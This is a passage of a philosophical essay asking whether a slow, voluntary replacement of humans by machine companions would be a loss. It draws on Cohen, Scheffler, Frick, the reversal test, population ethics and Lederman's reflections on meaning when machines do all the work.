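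Nebel prefers a version of conservatism that protects only things that can fare well or badly, such as people but not statues. This version gives little reason to preserve humanity in this case, because the falling population destroys no one. Everyone lives a full life and dies of old age. Unless humanity as a whole can fare well or badly, it's hard to see what anyone has failed to protect.

How long a reason for keeping valuable things lasts also depends on what the reason is. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) bases it on people's attachments, which are painful to break. If that is the whole reason, it weakens as people become attached to machines instead, and eventually nobody may be left who would feel the pain. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) notes that the value of a thing's history can explain many of Cohen's examples.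 This explanation would protect humanity better, because a newly built successor would not have lived through the ice ages or written the Psalms, even if it knew everything about them.

### Work for people who come later

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. Extinction seems special because nobody outlives those who die. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) examined why this matters to people who will be dead either way. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live to a normal age but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths.

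Scheffler thought few people would shrug this off on the grounds that they wouldn't be there, or try to work out whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all torture. He expected them to lose interest in much of what they were doing. They would have less reason to pursue cancer research, because a cure might be decades away and would help people only briefly even if it came tomorrow. They would also have less reason to reform institutions, put up buildings or have children, and he wasn't sure that historians and novelists would carry on. Since people do all these things now, knowing that they themselves will die, he concluded that in some ways the survival of other people matters more to them than their own.

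In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler also considered a version in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expected the result to be "apathy, anomie, and despair". *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (Hiller 2023) argues that social scientists should test this psychological prediction. Hiller adds that the characters in Scheffler's example, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, face both their own deaths and the absence of any later generation, so we can't tell from their despair which loss is worse.

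A decline over a thousand years is much less alarming than an asteroid. A cancer researcher today would still have billions of future patients. The trouble comes near the end, when the last few hundred people face a situation like the one in Scheffler's story because of choices their ancestors made.

Even they might have a comfort that the asteroid's victims lack. Scheffler thinks people like to be outlived by those they love because the future then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Someone whose partner and friends are machines may expect them all to outlive her. People also pass on their values through traditions, and machines that cared about these traditions could keep up a choir's repertoire or a religion's festivals. So by Scheffler's argument, people who love machines would have much less reason to mind the end of humanity than people today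 have.

Scheffler's later work has the same limitation. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) bases much of the concern for humanity's future on what people already value and want to preserve. Metz agrees in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (2016) that attachment to humanity explains the concern better than the wish to contribute to it. As Nebel explains, Cohen thinks a valuable thing gives people reason to preserve it whether or not they care about it, while Scheffler thinks the reason depends on their valuing it. On Scheffler's view, people who value humanity now have reason to prevent a future in which nobody does, but it is hard to say what mistake the inhabitants of that future would be making.

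Johann Frick's argument in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) doesn't depend on attachment in this way. Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy lives make the world better, and the other is that humanity has final value and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. As the population falls, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible sees an enormous loss in the first generation, when four billion people are missing. Someone who values humanity itself may be content with eight million people living well, roughly as many as there were when farming began, and sees a loss only if the decline never stops.

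Frick's reason depends on what "humanity" means. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on that question, suggests that people usually seem to mean something like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members, rather than just everyone now alive. An orchestra can replace all its players over a century and still be the same orchestra. If humanity is similar, it might survive in machines that carried on its music, jokes and quarrels, as Hanson's talk of descendants implies. But few people would call it the same orchestra if loudspeakers replaced the players. Whether machines would be more like new players or more like loudspeakers again depends partly on whether they are conscious.

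### Is this just a preference for what we have?

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, the tendency to favour an arrangement simply because it is the present one. If people object to changing some quantity in either direction, they ought to explain why the present amount is about the best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

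Someone who thinks four billion people would be worse than eight should therefore say whether sixteen billion would be better. If it wouldn't be, they need a reason to think today's number is about right, such as the amount of farmland. But objecting to having no people at all doesn't require a view about the best number. A person can think any population from ten million to twenty billion would be fine and still object to zero.

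The test is more troubling when we apply it to the kind of being that inhabits the planet. Suppose conscious machines had lived on Earth for 300,000 years, with their own songs and friendships. Hardly anyone would recommend that they stop copying themselves and leave the planet to a newly designed animal that ages, falls ill and forgets most of what it learns. A person who would keep the machines in that world and the humans in this one seems to favour whichever kind of being was there first.

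Cohen could accept this description, because he defends favouring valuable things that already exist. The example is a problem only for those who said they wanted to keep humans because humans are better. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, so nobody has to defend a bias towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that risk and the difficulty of the transition can be good reasons to leave things as they are. Risk is a serious reason here because no people would be left to change their minds, whereas a generation that tires of machine music can take up the violin again.

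Another reply to those who mourn humanity is that never existing harms nobody, so none of the 256 billion people missing from the falling population is worse off. This is a reasonable answer to someone who counts missing happy lives as the loss, but not to Cohen or Frick, who never claimed that the loss was to the missing people.

The reply is also hard to state precisely. It usually rests on what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. "Neither better nor worse" has to mean something looser than "equally good". For example, someone may find neither of two careers better, and a small pay rise in one may not change that. If adding a person left the world exactly as good as before, then adding a child with a wellbeing of 5 would be exactly as good as adding the same child with a wellbeing of 7, but the second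 is obviously better.

Frick discusses John Broome's objection that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can stop real harms from counting. Suppose two parents would each have a wellbeing of 6 with a child, and slightly less without one because they would be lonely. Their loneliness ought to make the childless outcome worse. But if adding or removing a child makes two outcomes so hard to compare that small differences can't settle which is better, the loneliness may not count against the childless outcome at all. In the falling population, the absence of billions of people could likewise keep the loneliness of the last few hundred from counting. Anyone who says that the decline harms nobody still has to find a way to count the harm to people who do exist.

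### Comfortable and no longer needed

Lederman, who teaches philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin, writes about the people who would live through such a change. In the future he imagines, machines do all the work anyone needs and humans live in comfort. He says he regularly has fits of dread at the prospect, and he tries to work out whether they are justified.

He grew up thinking that making a discovery was one of the best things a life could contain, and machines might make all the discoveries first. But he came to doubt that being first matters. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved a vast number of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse.

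Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that losing such work would be a real loss, but not a loss overall. Most work is worse than professors imagine. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who had quit and cycled to Tibet and back, wrote a post in praise of "lying flat" that started a movement among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives somebody of the chance to be a hero.

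People would still have plenty to do. They could enjoy machine art and travel to Mars. They could take up what Lederman calls artificial projects, following the philosopher Bernhard Suits, who defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Examples include running a marathon and skiing to the South Pole when a plane could fly there. People could still try to understand mathematics after machines had proved the theorems. They could also work on their own characters, which no machine can do for them.

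Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this would be enough. One argued that most people can't find meaning in life without real objectives beyond games. Another had been retired for more than four years, spent his time on films, books and video games, and was happy without looking for meaning. Lederman suspects that attitudes like his own come largely from upbringing. His parents taught him to be proud of contributing to society, and he doesn't think he would know how to be proud of a life of games, though his grandchildren might.

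The most important item on Lederman's list is the love of family and friends, and it is the one that a replacement humans preferred would take away or change. He discusses a suggestion in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that loving parents might even hand over the care of their children to a robot, since it would never lose its temper. Lederman replies that people may gain so much from helping one another in small ways that it wouldn't matter if they did it worse than a robot.

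This reply can go further, because people often want a particular person rather than the best available service. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a more attentive stranger would not replace him. Cohen recognised this kind of value as well as the value of particular things, writing that people value some things because of their own special relation to those things. People who are useless to the economy can therefore still matter to one another, however much machines improve.

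But they matter in this way only while other people want them. Suppose a man's wife, brother and old friends all come to prefer machine company. He has as much money as before, and a machine partner who is kinder than any of them were. Somebody still wants him if the machine is conscious and attached to him in particular, but nobody does if it feels nothing for him or for its next user and would treat both just as warmly.
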